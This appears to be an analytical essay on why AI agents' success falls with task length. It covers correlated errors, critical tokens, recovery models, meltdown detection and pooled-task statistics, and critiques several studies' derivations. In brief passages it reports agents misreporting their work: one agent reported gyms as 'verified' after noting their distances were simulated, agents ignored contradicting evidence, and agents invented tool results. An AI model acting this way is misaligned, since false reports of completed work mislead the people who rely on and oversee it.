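If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, their covariance is 0.09. Both steps then succeed in exactly 90% of runs, but the bound gives a maximum of exp(−0.2 − 0.09), or 75%. The covariance term in the bound has the wrong sign. The exact probability that both steps succeed is (1 − ε)² + ρε², so positive covariance raises it.

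Clustering doesn't change the average number of failed steps, which is Tε. A larger variance around that average means more runs with many failures, but in these models it also means more runs with none. Since a run succeeds only if no step fails, it is a mistake to infer a lower chance of success from the larger variance.

Khanal and colleagues also state that correlated failures make the probability that a task fails at least proportional to ε × exp(ρT). This can't hold for long tasks, because the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

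They write that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and that an agent tends to persist in a wrong tool call or hypothesis. If every error is fatal, this persistence doesn't change the success rate, because the run has already failed at the first error. It lowers the success rate only when the run could have recovered from the error.

Suppose an agent makes a small, non-fatal slip at the first step in 10% of runs. The second step succeeds 90% of the time after a clean first step, but only 50% of the time after a slip. Its overall success rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%, compared with 90% if slips didn't affect later steps. On a longer task, a growing share of the runs that haven't failed contain a slip, so the failure rate per step rises, and success can fall faster than the first few steps would suggest.

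The two steps in this example are positively correlated, but the loss comes from the second step's lower success rate. An evaluator who tests that step alone, from a clean start, will measure 90% and overestimate success on the full task.

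## Hard steps that decide the outcome

An agent fixing a software bug might take two hundred actions, such as opening files, running tests and editing code. Most of these actions almost never fail, but the agent may well misjudge the cause of the bug. If most tasks have a bottleneck like this, nearly all the risk is in a few steps, and neither the average success rate per step nor the number of steps is a good predictor of whether the agent will complete the task.

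### Unequal steps lower the product

A task with ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time. If nine of the steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 9% of the time, the average step success rate is still 90%, but the task succeeds only 8% of the time.

For independent steps, inequality always works in this direction. If p₁ to pₙ are the success probabilities of the steps, then

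p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ ((p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n)ⁿ

with equality only when all the steps are equally reliable. Mathematicians call this the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. To see why it holds, take two steps with success probabilities a and b, and give both of them the average instead. The average over the whole task stays the same, but the product of the two rises from ab to ab + (a − b)²/4. Evening out more pairs keeps raising the product until all the steps are equal.

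Moderate differences in difficulty between steps lower a task's success rate only slightly. If ten independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, the task succeeds 35% of the time. If five succeed 99% of the time and five succeed 81% of the time, the average is still 90%, and the task succeeds 33% of the time. But if one step always fails and the other nine always succeed, the average is again 90% and the task never succeeds. An evaluator who finds that 90% of an agent's steps succeed therefore knows only that its success rate on ten independent steps is between 0 and 35%.

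### Length and the number of hard steps

Suppose a task has three hard steps that each succeed 80% of the time, and every other step succeeds 99.99% of the time. The middle column below shows how the task's reliability changes as easy steps are added. The last column shows the forecast from measuring the ten-step version, assuming all its steps are equally hard, and applying the independent-step formula.

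| Steps in the task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the ten-step version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 46% | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 19% | about 0 |

The forecast fails because it gives each added step the average risk of the first ten, but all the added steps are easy. The risk from easy steps still adds up, and in this example it matches the risk from the three hard steps at about 6,700 steps.

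The curve is nearly flat only because the number of hard steps stays at three. If one step in every hundred is hard, success falls exponentially again, as it does with a fixed share of key tokens, and halves about every 300 steps. Both patterns can occur in real work. Renaming a function across a thousand files takes one decision, applied many times, while running a company for a year brings new hard decisions every week.

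### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, uses a version of this model. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product needs n tasks, each done by one worker, and the value of the output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Each q is the expected share of the product's full value that the worker's task preserves. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time, or one who always takes 5% off its value.

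In such a product, raising one step's success rate from p to p′ multiplies the task's success rate by p′/p. In the example with nine steps at 99% and one at 9%, making the nine steps perfect would raise task success only from 8.2% to 9%, while raising the weak step from 9% to 18% would double task success. A developer who can afford a stronger model for only one step should therefore use it where it improves the step's success rate by the largest ratio.

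In Kremer's product every task matters, and the weakest one only sets an upper limit on the result. People often call this a weakest-link model, but in a chain, strengthening any link except the weakest does nothing.

Kremer also showed that grouping workers of similar skill raises total output. Suppose two products each need two workers, and the available workers have q values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Pairing workers with equal q gives an expected output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Unequal skill lowers the expected output of a single product if the workers' average q is fixed, but total output across several products is higher when the weak workers work on the same product than when they are spread out.

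### Key tokens

Arbuzov and colleagues apply the idea of a few hard steps to the tokens of a model's answer. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower error rate on the rest. How fast success falls depends on how k grows with n. Arbuzov and colleagues consider growth with the logarithm of n, growth with a fractional power such as the square root, and a fixed maximum. The table compares these with proportional growth, assuming a 1% error rate on key tokens, no other errors, and 90 key tokens in the first 1,000.

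| Growth in the number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The rows differ enormously, but the paper synthesises other researchers' results and runs no decisive test that would choose between them.

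One step in its theoretical argument is also wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues note that the chance of at least one serious error is at most k × e_key, however the errors depend on one another. Because this limit is higher than the failure probability under independence, they conclude that the independent model overestimates failure. That doesn't follow, because the true probability could be anywhere below the limit, including above the independent model's estimate.

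Their claim that about 9% of tokens are key comes from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which measured something different. The study compared the probability a model gave each token in government reports when it saw all the preceding text with the probability when it saw only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. Seeing the full text made fewer than 10% of tokens more than about seven times as probable.

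Those tokens depend on distant context, but they aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. Fang and colleagues' full selection rule excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with all the context. The share of tokens that count as dependent on distant context also varies with the threshold. In almost all the settings tested in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict when the available context doubled.

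### Resampling tokens and sentences

Resampling gives more direct evidence. Researchers stop a model partway through an answer, let it continue many times from that point, and record the outcomes. If the outcomes change sharply after a particular token is added, that token strongly affects the result.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations of each. In one question about an American actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

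A statistical test found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of the puzzles about joining the last letters of names, between 27% and 43% of the mathematics and general question-answering problems, and none of the coin-flip puzzles. In most answers, the test detected no turning point, and the chance of switching to a different answer built up slowly over many tokens, although a few tokens carried a large risk. A switch can be an error, but it can also correct a wrong answer.

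Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, studied only wrong answers. They took 100 by a small Llama-3 model from each of two maths problem sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and sampled 64 continuations from every token. They call a token critical if it is the first from which all 64 continuations fail and the success rate stays below 5% afterward. They found a critical token in 199 of the 200 answers, but the definition nearly guarantees this, because every wrong answer must at some point become impossible to correct.

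In their next experiment, they blocked the critical token and made the model choose another. The model then reached the right answer about 30% of the time in a single try, and for more than 90% of the problems, at least one of 64 tries succeeded. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which uses paraphrased questions to locate critical tokens, reports that replacing those tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

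The critical token and the error marked by human annotators differed in 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers. In MATH, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 answers and after it in 31. The exact positions of the critical tokens are uncertain, though, because a token from which the model still succeeds 3% of the time has a 14% chance of producing 64 failures in a row.

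Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) defines a pivotal token by how much it changes the probability of eventual success, so a token can be pivotal without being wrong. In one algebra problem, the model could multiply both sides of an equation by the two denominators separately or cross-multiply. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly after cross-multiplying.

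Whole sentences show a similar pattern. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter model on ten MATH problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. They then compared the final answers from the first set with those from continuations in the second set where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

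One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first planned to count four digits for each 6, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. The arithmetic in that plan is correct, so better arithmetic would not have fixed the answer.

The ranking depends on the method. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Many of those calculations follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, yet the forced answer changes when the calculation appears. *Thought Branches* (2025) also reports that a model often regenerates the idea of a deleted sentence later on, so a sentence can look unimportant because the model would have reached its content anyway.

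Training experiments are weaker evidence because they identify the tokens worth training on, which may not be the tokens where answers fail. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), reinforcement learning that used only the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next worked at least as well as learning from every token. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found that the tokens that respond most to information about the answer were mostly words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", which can be replaceable.

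### Difficult steps and consequential steps

A step is difficult if the system often gets it wrong, and consequential if its outcome greatly changes the task's chance of success. Let f be the probability that the system gets a step wrong, A the task's success rate when the step goes right, and B its success rate when the step goes wrong. The overall success rate is A − f(A − B), so errors at this step lower the success rate by f × (A − B), the step's difficulty multiplied by its consequence.

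Copying an account number into a bank transfer is consequential but easy. If the agent gets it wrong once in 1,000 runs and a wrong number always ruins the task, these errors lower the task's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Choosing which drawer to search first is difficult but hardly matters if the agent can open the other one. Only a step that is both difficult and consequential is a bottleneck, and finding the cause of a bug may be one. If the agent fails at it half the time, and the task succeeds 90% of the time with the right cause and 5% with the wrong one, these failures lower the success rate by 42.5 points.

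In the independent-step model, any failed step ruins the task, so all steps are equally consequential and can differ only in difficulty. Many studies of critical tokens measure consequence instead. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines a token in a correct answer as critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. A model may still choose such a token correctly almost every time.

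### Critical steps in agents' runs

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answers questions by searching the web. They took 294 decision points from 70 tasks, resampled the agent's action at each one, and then let the agent continue by always choosing its most likely next token. At more than half of the points, the choice of action made almost no difference to the final score. At about 10%, the standard deviation of the score was above 0.4.

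If the score is 0 or 1, a standard deviation above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success. The measure therefore finds steps where the agent sometimes chooses well and sometimes badly. It misses a step that the agent gets wrong every time, because the score is then always 0, so the worst bottlenecks would look the same as steps that don't matter. The developers of Phi-4 met a related limit. Pivotal tokens were rare on very easy and very hard problems, so they kept only problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

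A stronger model can reveal some of the missing bottlenecks. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) started with failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, proposed five alternative actions at each step, and a scoring prompt was used to find steps where the agent's own action scored poorly and an alternative scored well. The small agent then continued from those alternatives. If it completed the task, Li and colleagues counted the step as a verified critical step.

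Training on these steps, 16% of the total, raised accuracy on 103 questions from GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, from about 36% to 49.5%, beating training on every step by at least five percentage points. But a single successful continuation doesn't prove that the new action caused the success. If the agent had a 20% chance of succeeding from that point anyway, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time. Rerunning the agent from its original action the same number of times would measure how often it succeeds without the new action.

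Successful runs also contain steps that the task didn't need. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a test in the household simulation ALFWorld that removes one step from a successful run and replays the others. In one run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table but first spent four actions looking in two irrelevant drawers. The task could still be completed without those actions. Counting every action would overstate the number of steps that have to succeed, as would counting an agent's retries.

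### The decisive step of a failed run

When an agent fails, its developers want to know which step caused the failure. To help answer this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a collection of logs with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. In each system, several language-model agents work together on questions that require web searches and other tools. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and one, Magentic-One, was built by hand.

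Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive step. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and naming the responsible agent and step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these by discussion. They did not rerun the systems to test their judgments of what a correction would have done.

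The formal definition also adjusts the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even if the agents recovered from it, because the steps before it were already right and the later ones are corrected too. If the agents instead had to finish the run themselves after the correction, a run with two separate fatal mistakes might have no decisive step, because correcting either one would leave the other. In practice, the experts looked for the mistake most responsible for the failure.

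Other definitions can pick a different step in the same run. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the action after which failure is inevitable. Suppose an agent misreads a travel date at step 3, ignores a warning about it at step 10 and buys a non-refundable ticket at step 12. The decisive step is step 3 under the Who&When rule and step 12 under the inevitability rule. The critical tokens of Lin, Liang and colleagues are closer to the inevitability rule, since they mark the point where continuations stop succeeding.

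Language models did poorly at reproducing the experts' labels. The best results were 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step, and only 8.77% for the step in Magentic-One's logs. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) questions whether every failure has a single cause. In its example, an outdated search result leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent follows the plan correctly, and a checker notices too late. It recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence can't separate the possible causes. Researchers have also re-annotated the Who&When logs to study how errors spread.

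These labels can't show that a few difficult steps cause most failures. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it has no data on how often agents get the same step right. Suppose a task has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. It fails in 63% of runs, and each failed run has a decisive step, even though all the steps are equally difficult. Running the same task many times would settle the question, because a real bottleneck would cause decisive errors at the same step repeatedly.

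## Errors that change later steps

How much carry-over costs on a long task depends largely on how often the agent corrects its errors in time.

### Going off track and coming back

Suppose a run is off track if it contains an uncorrected error and clean otherwise. At each step, a clean run goes off track with probability q, and an off-track run becomes clean again with probability r. The run succeeds if it is clean at the end.

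If a run has a 3% chance of going off track at each step (q = 0.03) and can never recover (r = 0), about 5% of runs are still on track after 100 steps, as in the independent-step formula. If off-track runs have a 20% chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.2), the share on track falls to about 87% within twenty steps and stays there, however long the task is, because as many runs then recover at each step as go off track. In general, the share settles at r / (q + r). Miranda's proposed alternative to LeCun's curve is a model of this kind.

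Some errors can't be undone, for example because the agent has already sent an email or used up its budget. Suppose a run that is off track also has a 5% chance at each step of failing permanently. The table shows the share of clean runs when q = 0.03.

| Model | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 74% | 5% | about 0 |
| Recovery (r = 0.2) | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Recovery (r = 0.2), but some errors become permanent | 86% | 53% | 0.4% |

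A run that is off track is four times as likely to recover as to fail for good, so one error in five now becomes permanent. The probability of success still falls exponentially, but it halves about every 127 steps instead of every 23.

The rate of permanent failure also rises during the run. No run can fail permanently at the first step, 0.15% do at the second, and the rate levels off near 0.55% after about ten steps.

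In this example, halving q increases the halving length from 127 to 242 steps, and doubling r increases it to 220, so better recovery helps almost as much as fewer errors. Wang and colleagues use the same three-state model with illustrative numbers. In their example, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not permanently failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

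Attempts to recover can also spoil a run that was going well. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tests an add-on that lets robot-control models back up and try again. One model succeeded 124 times for every failure on a set of short tasks, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lose more runs than rescuing every failure would gain. For another model, the add-on raised success by about 7 percentage points on the longest tasks and changed it by less than half a point on the short ones. But the researchers chose the add-on's settings using the long tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

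### Failed edits

Data from a coding agent suggest that the chance of recovery falls as failed attempts accumulate, whereas the model above assumes it stays the same. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes an agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, that tries to fix reported problems in real software projects. When it set out to make an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed attempt, that rate dropped to 57.2%, and it fell further with each additional failure.

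Wang and colleagues cite these figures as consistent with a failure rate that rises after errors. The 90.5% includes edits that worked only after retries, so it overstates the success rate of a single attempt. The two figures imply that about 78% of first attempts succeeded, since 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.57 is about 0.905. If every retry also had a 78% chance of success, 95% of the edits that failed once would succeed within two more attempts, compared with the reported 57%.

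A failed edit might make the next attempt worse, for example by filling the agent's context with bad code. The failure might also just mean that the edit was hard from the start, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

In 23.4% of the tasks the agent failed to solve, it got stuck making one failing edit after another. About half of the failures were fixes that were wrong or too narrow. A language model assigned these categories, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 87% of the time on a validation set.

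An agent that struggles for a long time also uses up its budget. On the full set of tasks, the agent solved 266 of the 1,589 where it chose to submit its edits, but only 20 of the 630 where it hit the cost limit and the system submitted whatever edits it had made.

### Where errors start in failed runs

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 88 of them from the Who&When collection. A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. The researchers had no human annotations of the same kind for comparison, but in 59% of the Who&When runs, the error Claude recorded was within one step of the decisive step that human experts had chosen.

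In the Who&When runs, the error started a median of 18% of the way through. It started before the step that experts had marked as decisive in 37 of the 88 runs, at that step in 40 and after it in 11. When it started earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. Agents kept and reused wrong information in 74 of the 95 runs.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on the evidence in only seven. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence but either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

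Replanning often failed to help because it changed the agents' next action but not the false belief behind it. Claude judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

These results are weak evidence about how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded only errors that led to the failure, which excludes any error an agent noticed and fixed. Their finding that no response in any of the 95 runs fully removed the error follows almost directly from this selection. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's starting point came after the experts' decisive step, the agents had repaired the mistake at that step and then failed because of another one. Estimating r would also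 require successful runs.

Some of the failures also had little to do with errors carrying over from earlier steps. In 26 of Magentic-One's 58 runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Two other studies that Wang and colleagues cite give stronger evidence that errors carry over to later steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, then inserted wrong earlier outputs into the models' work records, and the models' later accuracy fell. In the other study, across repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, a tool call that departed from the standard path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would too.

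### Success on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues' benchmark has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, from five minutes or less to two hours or more. Ten open-weight models each attempted every task three times in each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

In the basic set-up, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The decline depended heavily on the type of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

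Khanal and colleagues claim that persistent errors make success fall faster than pⁿ. Their derivation contains a sign error, and the claim also depends on how they measure task length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 to 120 minutes. They treat the longer tasks as four times as long, so the pⁿ forecast is 0.758⁴, or 33%, which is higher than the observed rate. Measured in human time, the longer tasks are at least six times as long, so the forecast is at most 19%, which is lower than the observed rate.

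The difference is much larger for the strongest models. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest, which take a person at least 24 times as long. With task length measured in human working time, the formula would predict at most 17% for the longest tasks.

Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent had finished its first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Errors from earlier subtasks can't explain this rise, because these runs had no earlier subtasks. Some errors may have carried over between tool calls within the first subtask, but the first subtasks of the long tasks may also have been harder.

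### Detecting a meltdown

Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as an agent ceasing to make coherent progress and starting to loop, contradict what it saw earlier or invent tool results. Their detector uses only the tool names from the agent's last five calls. It calculates their entropy, a measure of variety that is zero if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 bits if all five use different ones. The detector reports a meltdown if the entropy is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier.

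Five calls to three different tools have an entropy of at most 1.52 bits, so the detector can report a meltdown only if the agent has used at least four different tools. An ordinary bug fix, in which the agent lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file, reaches 1.92 bits and may trigger the detector. An agent that keeps calling the same tool has an entropy of zero.

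The highest meltdown rate was 19%, for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks, followed by 13% for MiniMax M2.5. The other eight models had rates between 0% and 4% on those tasks. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the two highest partial-credit scores on them. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use a wider range of tools, which is what the detector measures. Khanal and colleagues have not yet reported how often the detector's results match human judgments.

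Their software also stopped any run that repeated the same tool call three times within six steps. This saved money, but it made every such loop a failure, even if the agent would have escaped it.

### One operation, repeated many times

Tasks that repeat one simple operation make it easier to study the effect of length, because every step is about equally hard. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three such tasks. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. They had no tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right.

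Success stayed close to 100% for short strings and then fell sharply, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 symbols. Hou and colleagues call this an accuracy cliff and fit it with the formula

success on n symbols = exp(−a × n × gⁿ⁻¹)

where a is the initial error rate per symbol and g is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added symbol. If g = 1, success falls exponentially. If g is above 1, the exponent itself grows exponentially, which is why they call the fall double-exponential. With a = 0.001 and g = 1.05, success is 98% at 10 symbols, 58% at 50 and about 0.0004% at 100. With g = 1, it would still be 90% at 100.

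*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, ICML 2026) proposes a different formula with two parameters. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of earlier text. Raju and Netrapalli assume that attention is always slightly inaccurate and that the inaccuracies add up over the length of the task. The model writes a wrong token when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

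One parameter describes the amount of noise and the other the number of directions in which the accumulated error can point, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. With two directions, the formula simplifies to

success on n steps = 1 − exp(−(L / n)²)

where L is a length that depends on the noise. The table compares the three curves after setting each to 50% at 100 steps, with g = 1.03 in the double-exponential formula.

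| Steps | Constant failure rate | Double-exponential | Accumulated error, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 92% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | about 0 | 16% |
| 800 | 0.4% | about 0 | 1% |

Both newer formulas fall faster than pⁿ if p is estimated from short tasks. If a system succeeds on 98% of 25-step tasks, the independent-step formula gives a success rate above 90% at 100 steps, while the double-exponential formula gives 50%.

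On very long tasks, the accumulated-error formula and a constant failure rate give different predictions. The accumulated-error formula turns into a power law, so in this example each doubling of a long task's length cuts success to about a quarter. At 800 steps, it predicts more successes than a constant failure rate does. Telling the two apart at that length would take a lot of data. Raju and Netrapalli usually tested 200 prompts at each length, so a 1% success rate would produce only about two correct answers.

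They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, covering eight tasks such as reversing lists and doing arithmetic. Their formula fitted most of the results well, but failed completely in one case and overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on short lists. They assumed that the typical accumulated error grows in proportion to length, as it would if the small errors were correlated. Growth with the square root of length, which uncorrelated errors would produce, fitted about as well, but they chose proportional growth because it made the other parameter easier to interpret.

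### Why accuracy falls off a cliff

Hou and colleagues interpret the cliff as compounding errors, with early mistakes making later ones more likely. But one wrong symbol already makes the whole answer wrong, so mistakes after the first can't lower accuracy further. To produce the cliff, the error rate must rise even in answers that contain no mistakes so far.

Length itself could cause this. A longer task gives the model more near-identical symbols to keep apart, which may make it harder to attend to the right one. This fits Raju and Netrapalli's account, in which small inaccuracies build up before any wrong token appears. The model could also carry over an error by copying a mistake from its written reasoning into the answer, and a score based only on the final answer wouldn't show this.

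Hou and colleagues derive their formula from a model of magnets, adapted so that every pair of symbols has a random influence on each other's correctness. They use the geometric mean of the success rate over many random sets of influences. The experiments measure the ordinary average, which is never lower than the geometric mean, so the derivation may exaggerate the fall in the success rate.

Splitting a task into pieces tests whether the error rate rises with length. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to complete two separate 50-step pieces as one 100-step task. In the example with g = 1.05, splitting 100 symbols into two pieces raises the chance of success from 0.0004% to 34%, and splitting them into four raises it to 72%, assuming the model divides the task and joins the answers without error.

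Hou and colleagues tried this on the quantum-operator task by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash separately for two or three pieces. The model must also track a running multiplier across the whole string. When they ignored errors in this multiplier, both models improved about as much as the formula predicted. With those errors counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro still came close to the prediction, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell short. They attribute Flash's shortfall to extra errors in dividing and combining the work.

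Khanal and colleagues also recommend splitting long tasks, but they overestimate the benefit. They estimate that success on the whole task would rise toward the success rate on one short piece, even though every piece has to succeed. If DeepSeek V3 has a 93% chance of completing each short piece, independently of the others, it completes three in a row 80% of the time, which is no better than its measured success rate on the longest tasks without splitting.

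## Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Shared causes, hard steps and carry-over all act within a single run. The pooling problem that Ord raised can occur without them, even when the steps of each task are independent and equally hard, because combining easy tasks with hard ones makes the steps appear dependent.

### A pool of two kinds of task

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a step success rate of 99% and the other half 90%, and that the steps in every task are independent. An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds of task apart can observe only their combined results.

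| Steps completed | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Whole pool | Forecast from the average step | Pool's failure rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 57% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 32% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 31% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 18% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The average step success rate is 94.5%, so the independent-step formula gives a 6% chance of success at 50 steps. The actual success rate across the pool is 31%, and almost all of the successes are on the easy tasks.

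The failure rate among surviving runs falls from 5.5% to about 1%, although no task's rate changes. Runs on hard tasks fail early, so after 50 steps 99% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

Across the pooled tasks, step successes are positively correlated. A run that has completed ten steps has a 72% chance of being on an easy task, so its eleventh step is more likely to succeed than its first was. Within either kind of task, ten successes don't change the eleventh step's chance of success. The arithmetic is the same as in the beta-binomial model, except that the step success rate varies between tasks rather than between runs. Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish the two cases, but a success curve can't.

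The falling failure rate is still useful for some forecasts. If an unfamiliar task has gone well for 50 steps, 99% is the right estimate of the chance that the next step succeeds. But the falling rate does not mean that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. If the agent did, splitting a long task into short pieces would lower the chance of completing it, whereas in this pool splitting makes no difference.

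### Aeroplanes, prisoners and progress that looks like failure

In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, first published in 1963), Proschan studied the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aeroplanes. The pooled times between failures suggested a failure rate that fell with time. When Proschan analysed each aeroplane separately, he found constant rates that differed between aeroplanes.

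Pooling items whose failure rates are constant or falling cannot produce a rising rate. At any moment the pool's rate is the average over the surviving items, and the items with the highest rates drop out fastest. If the items' rates are rising, the pool's rate can rise or fall. Carry-over could therefore make every task riskier as it goes on while the pooled failure rate falls.

In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, the demographers Vaupel and Yashin (1985) collected examples of this effect from other fields. Released prisoners, for instance, reoffend at a rate that declines with time since release. Each person's risk could be declining, or there could be two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant risk, and the second group soon reoffends and leaves the sample.

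They also showed that an improvement early in life can raise death rates later. If doctors save frail children, more frail people reach old age, and death rates among the old can rise although nobody's own risk has increased. The same would happen in the pool above if a developer eliminated all failures in the first 20 steps of the hard tasks and changed nothing else. The pool's failure rate at step 21 would rise from 2.2% to 6%, because every hard task would now reach that step.

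Vaupel and Yashin advise suspecting that a population is a mixture of different kinds of individuals when its pattern differs from the one that theory and evidence suggest for individuals. AI agents may be such a case. Hou and colleagues found that success on repetitive tasks falls faster than exponentially with length, while fits to METR's varied tasks show a failure rate that falls with length. The comparison is loose because the repetitive tasks were much shorter and the models did them without tools.

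### From unequal tasks to METR's logistic curve

Real benchmarks contain more than two levels of difficulty. Suppose instead that each task has its own constant failure rate λ per minute of human work, so that a task of t minutes succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Suppose also that λ follows an exponential distribution across tasks with mean 1/h, which makes low rates common and very high ones rare. The average success rate at length t is then

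∫₀^∞ h e^(−hλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

In a note for METR (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the statistician Alexander Barry gives the logistic curve that METR fits to each agent. In terms of task length it is

success at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With β = 1, the two formulas are identical. METR's curve with slope 1 is therefore exactly what tasks with constant failure rates produce if those rates have an exponential distribution.

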